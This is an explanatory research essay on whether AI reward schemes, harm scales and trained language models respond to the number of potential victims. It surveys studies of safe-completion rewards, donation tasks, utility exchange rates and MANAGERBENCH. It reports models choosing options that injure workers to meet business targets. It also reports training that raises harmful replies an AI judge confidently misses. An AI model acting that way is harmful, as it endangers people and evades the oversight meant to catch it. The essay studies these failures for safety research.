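| Instructions that could kill ten million people | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the penalty as proportional to severity, but this is true only of the milder violations. More severe violations all get a reward of 0, so the last two replies get the same reward. Because the reward is a product, even a safe reply would get 0 if it were completely unhelpful.

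The plateau matters when a model risks a severe violation to be more helpful. Suppose a cautious answer always earns 0.7, while a more detailed one earns 0.9 if it stays within policy and 0 if it is a severe violation. Training favours the detailed answer if fewer than about 22% of such answers are severe violations. That threshold is the same whether a violation could kill ten people or ten million.

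#### What happened to severe failures

Yuan and colleagues also had an AI judge grade the harmfulness of replies as negligible, low, moderate or high, by combining how severe the harm could be with how likely it was. They did not give the judge OpenAI's policy. They describe the grade as a way to evaluate trained models, not as part of the reward.

By this measure, the remaining failures were milder after safe-completion training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were rated moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Highly harmful replies made up 3.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies. The two models differ in many other ways, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the new reward.

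A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The team trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse unsafe requests and the other to give safe completions. Across a broader set of about 9,000 prompts, the second model's unsafe replies were again less severe. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 33% fewer of its replies as clearly unsafe, and more often found it the more helpful model.

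Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to replies that contain less usable detail. OpenAI's updated policy also has a criterion for how much a reply would help someone do harm. It allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not specific instructions. Less detail can make a reply less dangerous whether the danger is to one person or a city, so the improvement does not show that the models learned to respond to the number of potential victims.

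The high grade covers any harm whose worst case is severe, as well as moderate harms that are likely. A likely but moderate injury could therefore get the same grade as a pandemic. A very unlikely catastrophe is hard to grade, because it fits both the high grade, for its severity, and the negligible grade, for its low probability. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives an AI judge a harm scale from 1 to 5 based on how far a reply complies with a harmful request. On that scale, full instructions for a minor assault could get the same grade as full instructions for a massacre.

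### Making very low scores count for more

Developers often add a helpfulness reward to a harmlessness reward, which lets a very helpful reply compensate for being dangerous. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, changed the harmlessness reward before adding the two. They borrowed the idea from economic models in which bread matters enormously to a starving person and hardly at all to someone with plenty. In the version that worked best, a harmlessness reward r became

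- ln(r + 1) if r is above 0
- 2r if r is 0 or below

Suppose a dangerous reply has a helpfulness reward of 4 and a harmlessness reward of −3, while another reply has 0.5 for each. Both total 1 before the transformation. Afterward, the dangerous reply totals 4 − 6 = −2, and the other totals 0.5 + ln 1.5, or about 0.9.

The team trained versions of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with and without the transformation. An AI judge then compared each model's replies with those of the model trained on the original rewards. The judge was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, according to Maura-Rivero and colleagues' 2026 version of the paper. The win rates in the table exclude ties.

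| Change to the harmlessness reward | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above 0, doubled below 0 | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Logarithm above 0 only | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| Doubled below 0 only | 65% | 52% | 60% |

With both changes, the new model won about 34% of harmlessness comparisons, lost 11% and tied the rest. It was about as helpful as the original. With the logarithm alone, the model did poorly on helpfulness because it often avoided answering. These results suggest that the penalty for low rewards matters, but they come from one small model and depend heavily on the settings.

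This kind of transformation cannot restore a distinction that the reward model has lost. If harms to a thousand people and to ten million both have a reward of −3, doubling changes both to −6. Doubling can also make risky plans more attractive. In the example of the leaking chemical tank, it would raise the riskier plan's advantage in expected reward from 1.97 to 3.94. With β at 0.5, training would then multiply the odds of that plan by about 2,600 instead of 51.

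A steeper curve could help if the reward model ranks harms correctly. Suppose its reward falls by one point for every tenfold increase in injuries. A transformation that multiplies the penalty by ten for each point lost would make the penalty proportional to the number of injuries, and training would then favour the safer plan. But the same transformation would also turn a one-point error in the reward into a tenfold error in the penalty.

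### Whether training moves harm out of the judge's sight

Better average safety can hide a change in the kind of harm that remains. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Jev, a commercial AI judge that gives the probability that a reply is harmful. Developers can send replies to a stronger judge when Jev is unsure, but harmful replies that Jev confidently rates as safe don't reach that judge. The paper examines whether training pushes a policy towards these *confident misses*.

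The researchers tracked two quantities, the share of harmful replies that were confident misses and the number of confident misses among all replies to harmful prompts. These can move in opposite directions. If training cuts harmful replies from ten to three and confident misses from two to one, the share rises from 20% to 33%. Only a rise in the number would show that training had produced more harm that the judge missed.

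The team trained two open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt. In one condition, the reward was the probability that the reply was harmless. In another, it was 1 if Jev, an AI judge, rated the reply more likely harmless than harmful, and 0 otherwise. Two other AI judges were used to check for harm that Jev missed.

With the probability as the reward, confident misses became rarer in all eleven runs according to the main reference judge, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In the main Llama run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful prompts. With the two-level reward, confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, both on Llama. That reward still cut the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a standard safety test, from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer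 who looked only at HarmBench would have concluded that the training worked.

The form of the reward may matter because GRPO learns from differences in reward between replies. Each group contained eight replies to one prompt, and the policy learned nothing from a group whose replies all had the same reward. On Llama, this happened in 92% of the harmful-prompt groups with the two-level reward and in 70–75% when the reward was the probability. A plateau in a harm scale would have the same effect whenever all eight replies fell on the plateau, even if some endangered far more people than others.

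The evidence that harm moved is still tentative. Lee and colleagues did not test rewards with three or five levels, which would be closer to most harm scales. Their human audit included runs that used the probability reward but none that used the two-level one. In that audit, people labelled as harmful only 13.3% of the replies that Jev confidently passed and the main reference judge flagged, and the two annotators often disagreed. With WildGuard, a different judge, confident misses rose significantly in one run despite the probability reward, but the rise appeared under only one of the two reference judges.

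A smooth probability measures how confident the judge is that a response is harmful, not how severe the harm would be. A judge could be 99% sure that instructions for a stabbing are harmful and equally sure about instructions for starting a pandemic, and both would get a reward of 0.01.

Researchers could adapt the design to plateaus by tracking the number of people at risk instead of the judge's mistakes. In scenarios with a known number of potential victims, they could train one policy on a harm scale from 0 to 3 and another on a reward that keeps falling as the harm grows. When outcomes are uncertain, the 0–3 scale should shift the policy towards plans that rarely cause harm but can cause a catastrophe. The number of harmful incidents would not reveal this shift and might even fall, so the researchers would also have to measure the expected number of victims.

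### Rules and prohibitions

A written rule can forbid dangerous behaviour without measuring how bad each outcome is. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. One aim of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, was to prevent serious harm to users and others. Under the document's red-line principles, OpenAI's models should never facilitate "critical and high severity harms", such as torture, human trafficking and genocide.

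In the leaking chemical tank example, a rule against any plan that could injure more than a thousand people would exclude the plan with a 1% chance of injuring 10 million. Such a prohibition is appealing because nobody would have to decide how many times worse 10 million injuries are than 10. It would still exclude that plan if raters were completely insensitive to the number of injuries above a thousand.

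But the rule would not rank plans on the same side of the line. It would permit a plan that injures five people and one that injures 900 without preferring either. It also would not distinguish 2,000 injuries from 10 million, which matters if the tank is already leaking and every available plan crosses the line. OpenAI's list has the same limitation, since it includes both torture, which may have one victim, and genocide, which may have millions.

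A strict rule about what *could* happen may also forbid almost everything, because many ordinary actions have a tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. A developer can add a minimum probability, such as one in a million, but the model then has to estimate small risks. The rule would also allow a risk just below the minimum, however many people it threatened.

Training can turn a prohibition back into a reward with plateaus. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives a safe answer to a harmful prompt up to 1.5 points for safety and every unsafe answer 0. An unsafe answer can therefore lose at most 1.5 points on this part of the reward, whether it helps someone steal a bicycle or poison a city. Although the written rule may be absolute, a policy trained on a limited penalty can learn to accept some risk of breaking it if doing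 so raises another part of the reward enough.

A developer could avoid that trade-off by using the prohibition to block forbidden replies, however helpful, and graded penalties to choose among the rest. For emergencies where every option is forbidden, the developer could use the same penalties to find the least harmful one. Someone would still have to decide how quickly the penalties grow with the number of victims.

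## How trained models choose when the stakes grow

Experiments on trained language models have mixed results on how the models respond when more people are at risk. In a donation task, models gave less money as the number of victims rose. In a management task, they became more reluctant to cause harm as the share of people harmed grew. Neither task measures how much weight the models give to each additional victim, and small changes to the instructions changed the models' answers in both.

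### Five dollars for one child or three million

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) gave 16 models from nine organisations a series of ten donation experiments adapted from studies of people. In the basic task, the model reads that it has earned $5 for completing a survey and can give any whole number of dollars to the charity Save the Children. The seventh experiment varied the number of children in Mali who might starve, in six steps from 1 to 3,000,000.

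Across 2,492 answers, the average donation fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. The number of children explained only about 6% of the variation in donations overall, but it explained 33% for Meta's Llama 3 70B and none for IBM's Granite or Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

Flat donations would have been weak evidence of indifference, because a $5 budget leaves little room for a response. A model that gives $3.29 for one child can give at most 1.5 times as much for three million. Matching even the weak response in the American crime survey, which had an exponent of 0.17, would take a donation of about $41. A donor who cares equally about every child might also sensibly give the same amount each time, since $5 buys about as much food in a large famine as in a small one.

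The models could have given more, so the budget does not explain why donations fell. The text about a single victim described "a child named Amara, aged 6", while the text about larger numbers of children did not name them. Some of the drop may be due to the missing name and not the larger number.

Another of Raiyan's experiments reduces this problem by comparing one sick child with eight and giving the same kind of detail about each. Without personal details, the average donation was $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight. With a name, an age and a short life story for every child, the averages were $3.60 and $3.59. The eight children therefore received no more than the one, although the $5 limit applied here too.

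In both experiments, the instructions told the model it was a participant in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that followed this instruction well might imitate compassion fade, the decline in concern that some studies find in people, even if it would advise a charity differently. The results are therefore better evidence of what models have learned about people than of how they would allocate aid as assistants.

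### One described child against statistics about millions

Raiyan's first experiment compared a description of one child with statistics about food shortages affecting more than 20 million people in four African countries. The models gave an average of $4.06 for the child and $3.79 for the millions.

To compare models, Raiyan used Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers within each group. The standard deviation was about $1.20, so a gap of 27 cents gives a *d* of about 0.22. A positive *d* means the described child received more. The table shows seven of the models.

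| Model | Average for one described child | Average for millions in statistics | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

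Some models did the opposite and gave more for the millions. GPT-5.2 gave 68 cents more and DeepSeek-R1 30 cents more. The difference for Claude Opus 4.6 was only 5 cents and was not statistically significant. Its *d* of −0.30 looks larger because the model gave nearly the same answer every time, which makes the standard deviation very small.

Raiyan attributes these reversals to a preference for utilitarian reasoning, which weighs the total good done. But GPT-5.2's preference changed direction with the *temperature*, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. At a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, GPT-5.2 gave more for the described child ($4.20 against $3.80). At 0.7, it gave more for the millions ($4.00 against $3.00). OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B switched in the opposite direction. These switches make it hard to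 call either preference a settled value of these models.

Raiyan also had the models divide $5 between Rokia, a seven-year-old girl, and a general fund for a food crisis affecting millions. On average they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28. People who see both appeals, by contrast, usually prefer to help more victims. The models might have favoured Rokia because of the wording, since her standard description includes a promise that a gift will change her life for the better, while the standard statistics cover only the need. The small budget does not explain the preference, because the models could have moved money from her to the fund.

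### Before and after instruction tuning

Only the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B has gone through post-training, so comparing it with the base version gives a rough idea of what post-training changes. The *d* for the described child rose from 0.47 in the base version to 1.38 in the instruction-tuned one. Raiyan concludes that reinforcement learning from human feedback amplifies the preference for a described victim.

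Most of the rise in *d* comes from a smaller standard deviation rather than a wider gap between donations. The base model gave 86 cents more for the child than for the millions, and the instruction-tuned model gave 99 cents more. The standard deviation fell from about $1.80 to about 70 cents, partly because the instruction-tuned model gave the child the full $5 every time. With the base model's standard deviation, a gap of 99 cents would give a *d* of only 0.54. This figure is uncertain because the instruction-tuned model might have given the child more without the $5 limit.

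The comparison also does not isolate the effect of human ratings. Post-training usually starts with training on example answers, and the comparison includes no version of the model from after that stage but before preference training. Raiyan acknowledges that the versions may differ in their training data and in other ways, and calls the evidence suggestive. A base model can also struggle with the task. The smaller Llama 3 8B base model often failed to answer in the required format, and its instruction-tuned version answered $5 every time, so that pair cannot confirm the result.

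Even a clean comparison of this kind would measure the effect of a personal story as well as the response to numbers. A model could give more for Rokia than for millions of strangers because stories affect its choices more than statistics do, and still give more for ten million strangers than for ten.

### Harm as the price of meeting a target

A model gives up nothing by donating, but at work it may face a conflict between preventing harm and finishing its task. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts models in charge of businesses and services and gives each one a target. In one scenario, the model runs a farm and must raise the crop yield. It can choose an option that meets the target but injures some workers, or one that keeps them safe but misses the target. A parallel set of scenarios replaces the harm to people with damage to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

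| Model | Chose the option that avoids harm to people | Met the target by damaging objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 44.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% |

A model that weighed harms well would score high in both columns, and none of these models did. GPT-4o accepted harm to people more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always protected people, but it also hardly ever accepted damage to furniture, so its high score for protecting people may reflect a general tendency to avoid damage more than a judgement about how much is at stake.

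#### Severity as a rating and as a share

Simhi and colleagues tested in two ways whether models respond to how bad the harm is. In the first, 25 people compared the two options in a sample of scenarios and rated which was more harmful to humans, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged these ratings by industry and by type of harm, and used the averages to divide the scenarios into high-harm and low-harm groups. Models chose the safe option more often in the high-harm group, but many still often chose the harmful one.

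This test uses human ratings of severity rather than counts of victims. If the raters were insensitive to the number of people harmed, a model could match their ratings and be equally insensitive. The groups also differ in the kind of harm and the industry, and either difference could affect a model's choice.

The second test comes closer to measuring the response to numbers. The researchers set the share of people harmed at either 5% or 15%, and every model avoided harm more often at 15%. This is good evidence that models can respond in the right direction when more people are at risk. However, the test covers only a threefold increase, and a larger share can still mean fewer people, since 15% of a farm's 40 workers is six people and 5% of a city of a million is 50,000. The harms were also fairly limited, such as minor injuries, temporary illness and eviction, so the test does not show how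 models treat mass deaths.

#### Recognising harm without avoiding it

The models that chose harmful options could generally identify them as harmful. When Simhi and colleagues asked which of two options was more harmful, the models' average ratings were close to people's. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the harmful options as slightly more harmful than people did, yet chose them 44% of the time.

Adding an instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters" cut Gemini's rate of avoiding harm from 56.0% to 0.7%. The rate fell from 87.5% to 76.4% for GPT-5 and from 95.9% to 89.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. A model can therefore rate harm well on a test and still give it little weight when it acts, and better ratings would not necessarily correct that.

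### Values inferred from forced choices

Another approach is to infer a model's values from many choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of statements about the world, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked which they would prefer to be true. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, because some models tended to pick the same letter when they had no clear preference.

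They then gave each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much the model values it. Their method comes from Thurstone, who had used comparisons to measure the seriousness of crimes. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average μ with a standard deviation σ, so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any gap into a probability. If a language model prefers x in 84% of its answers, the gap between the two averages equals the square root in the formula. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a gap depends on how consistently the language model chooses.

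#### The logarithmic curve

To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues included outcomes with different numbers of people saved. They then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

In this formula, N is the number of lives, a sets how quickly utility grows with that number, and b sets the starting level. Every tenfold increase in lives therefore adds the same amount of utility.

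The apparent scope insensitivity here could come from the researchers' choice of a logarithmic curve. As long as a is positive, such a curve shows each further life adding less utility, whatever the data look like. There is some support for the choice. The team first estimated a separate utility for every quantity without assuming any shape, and in a test of GPT-4o with different amounts of wellbeing, the logarithmic curve passed very close to those estimates. However, the team dropped any group whose estimates fitted the curve badly, so the published results leave out the cases that would count most against it.

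Even a perfect fit wouldn't establish what the curve measures. It might show only that GPT-4o chooses 100 lives over 10 about as consistently as it chooses 1,000 over 100. If GPT-4o also used the curve to make decisions under uncertainty, it would treat saving 100 people for certain as equal to a coin toss between saving one person and saving 10,000, because ln(100) is halfway between ln(1) and ln(10,000). The coin toss would save about 5,000 people on average.

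Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. But their examples involve money and elections, and a direct test would need gambles over numbers of lives.

#### How a flat curve inflates exchange rates

The study became known for its *exchange rates*, which measure how many lives in one country a model values as much as one life in another. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life.

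When a model's utilities hardly change with the number of people, such rates can look extreme even if the model only slightly prefers one country. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same a. An exchange rate of 10 then means that their starting levels differ by a × ln(10). If a were half as large and the difference in starting levels stayed the same, the exchange rate would be 100.

### How the wording changes the values

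A critic who reran the released code argued that GPT-4o may not have understood the questions as choices about whom to save. The two options might be that 600 Christians were saved from a terminal illness or that 500 Muslims were, with no mention of what happened to the group the model didn't choose. The critic changed the questions to make clear that this group would die.

| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
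|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The paper's first author replied that the team had meant the options as two pieces of news, not as mutually exclusive choices. The author agreed that the paper should have made this clearer. On this view, the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities should differ. The author also accepted that models do not have a single utility function, and said that exchange rates came much closer to one when models could reason before answering.

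This reply supports the method but weakens the case for reading the exchange rates as the value of a life. The critic pointed out that news of an American saved from malaria also suggests an outbreak in the United States, where the disease is rare. Someone could find that news worse than news of a Nigerian saved from malaria and still value both lives equally.

The same ambiguity may affect the curve for numbers of lives. News that 10,000 people have survived a deadly illness also implies that 10,000 people had it, so a model might respond weakly to the larger number even if it doesn't value each additional person less. The critic tested the comparisons between groups but not this explanation.

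#### The same choice in a news article or a vlog

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's utilities stay the same when it chooses as part of another task. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either with no further context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

The order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But the exchange rates were much less stable. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money that a model treated as equal to a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89.

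These shifts can change which outcome a model prefers. In the school essay, for six of the seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

Every human outcome in this study was one death prevented or one year of life added, so the study does not show whether a model's response to numbers also depends on context. But it gives reason to doubt that a curve measured with a bare questionnaire would hold while the model was doing other work. Trhlik and colleagues report that the bare questionnaire often gave unusual results compared with the other contexts, so it is not a neutral baseline.

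### Where insensitivity could come from

The early informal test of gpt-3.5-turbo, *does chat gpt display scope insensitivity*, suggested that models might inherit biases from their training text or discover them independently as useful shortcuts. Preference training and prompt wording could also cause these biases. The evidence is clearest for prompt wording, because researchers can change the prompt while keeping the model the same.

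#### The prompt

Raiyan prompted models to reason in different ways before choosing a donation. Without such a prompt, their preference for a described child had an effect size (*d*) of 0.15. It rose to 0.41 when they were told to think step by step about the situation, the number of people a donation could help and the most effective use of the money. It fell to −0.05, which was not significantly different from zero, when they were told to consider lives saved per dollar and total welfare. Asking the models to compare benefits and costs therefore removed the preference, but merely mentioning the number of people did not.

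Warning models about the bias did not help either. When Raiyan told them that people respond more strongly to individuals than to statistics, their donations for the described child stayed the same and their donations for the millions fell by 18 cents. Almost all the models could explain the effect correctly when asked.

Changing how a dilemma describes its consequences can also change a model's choice, even when the consequences stay the same. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule could prevent harm. They added phrases such as "to prevent greater loss of life" without changing the number of people involved. Most models became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

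On average, the models responded more to these phrases about consequences than to emotional descriptions or to the victim being a relative. The 132 people in a smaller survey shifted less for consequences (8 points) than for emotional descriptions (11) or relatives (12). Models may rely less on feeling than people do, but this is not evidence that they take the number of victims into account.

The prompt can also determine whether a model takes harm into account at all. In a driving simulation, six reasoning models killed animals in more than 84% of encounters when their instructions did not mention morality, although they could steer around rocks. With a moral instruction, five of the six killed animals in fewer than 6% of encounters.

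#### Text from before preference training

The base Llama model already gave more for one described child than for millions, so preference training is not necessary for that bias. Marks and Vollberg found an almost flat curve when a base model rated wins and losses, which suggests the same, although they consider that result preliminary.

Models also pick up human preferences that are of no obvious use to them. In choices involving small amounts of money in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), people's preference for a particular currency affected the models' answers about as strongly as the amount on offer did. The models had no use for either currency, so imitation is a plausible explanation. But these were finished models, which could have learned the preference at any stage of training.

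Moral dilemmas offer similar evidence. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agreed most when the numbers, or the aim of reducing harm, strongly favored one answer. Yet they treated pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley differently from pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, although both actions sacrifice one person to save five in the standard versions. The paper attributes the difference to the way human cultures describe such acts, and adds that safety training may have reinforced it.

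Mazeika and colleagues suggest that larger models have similar utilities because their pretraining text overlaps. Trhlik and colleagues also favour pretraining as the source of the shifts between contexts, because the shifts appeared in models from three countries and with different designs. Neither argument rules out later training, since developers in different countries may also use similar methods and data after pretraining.

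#### Preference training

The evidence for preference training is the weakest, because none of these experiments compares one model before and after that stage alone. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) mentions post-training as one possible reason larger models in its tests were not reliably less sensitive to context. Those tests were about shopping, with cues that emphasized either pleasure or usefulness.

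According to the policy formula, when two replies earn equal rewards, training preserves the odds that the reference model gave them. A reward that ignores the number of victims could therefore preserve a pretraining bias towards a described child, but the bias would grow only if the reward favoured that child, perhaps because raters like replies that sound more sympathetic.

Post-training does not always lead models to give more for the described child, either. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were both post-trained, and both gave more on average for the millions.
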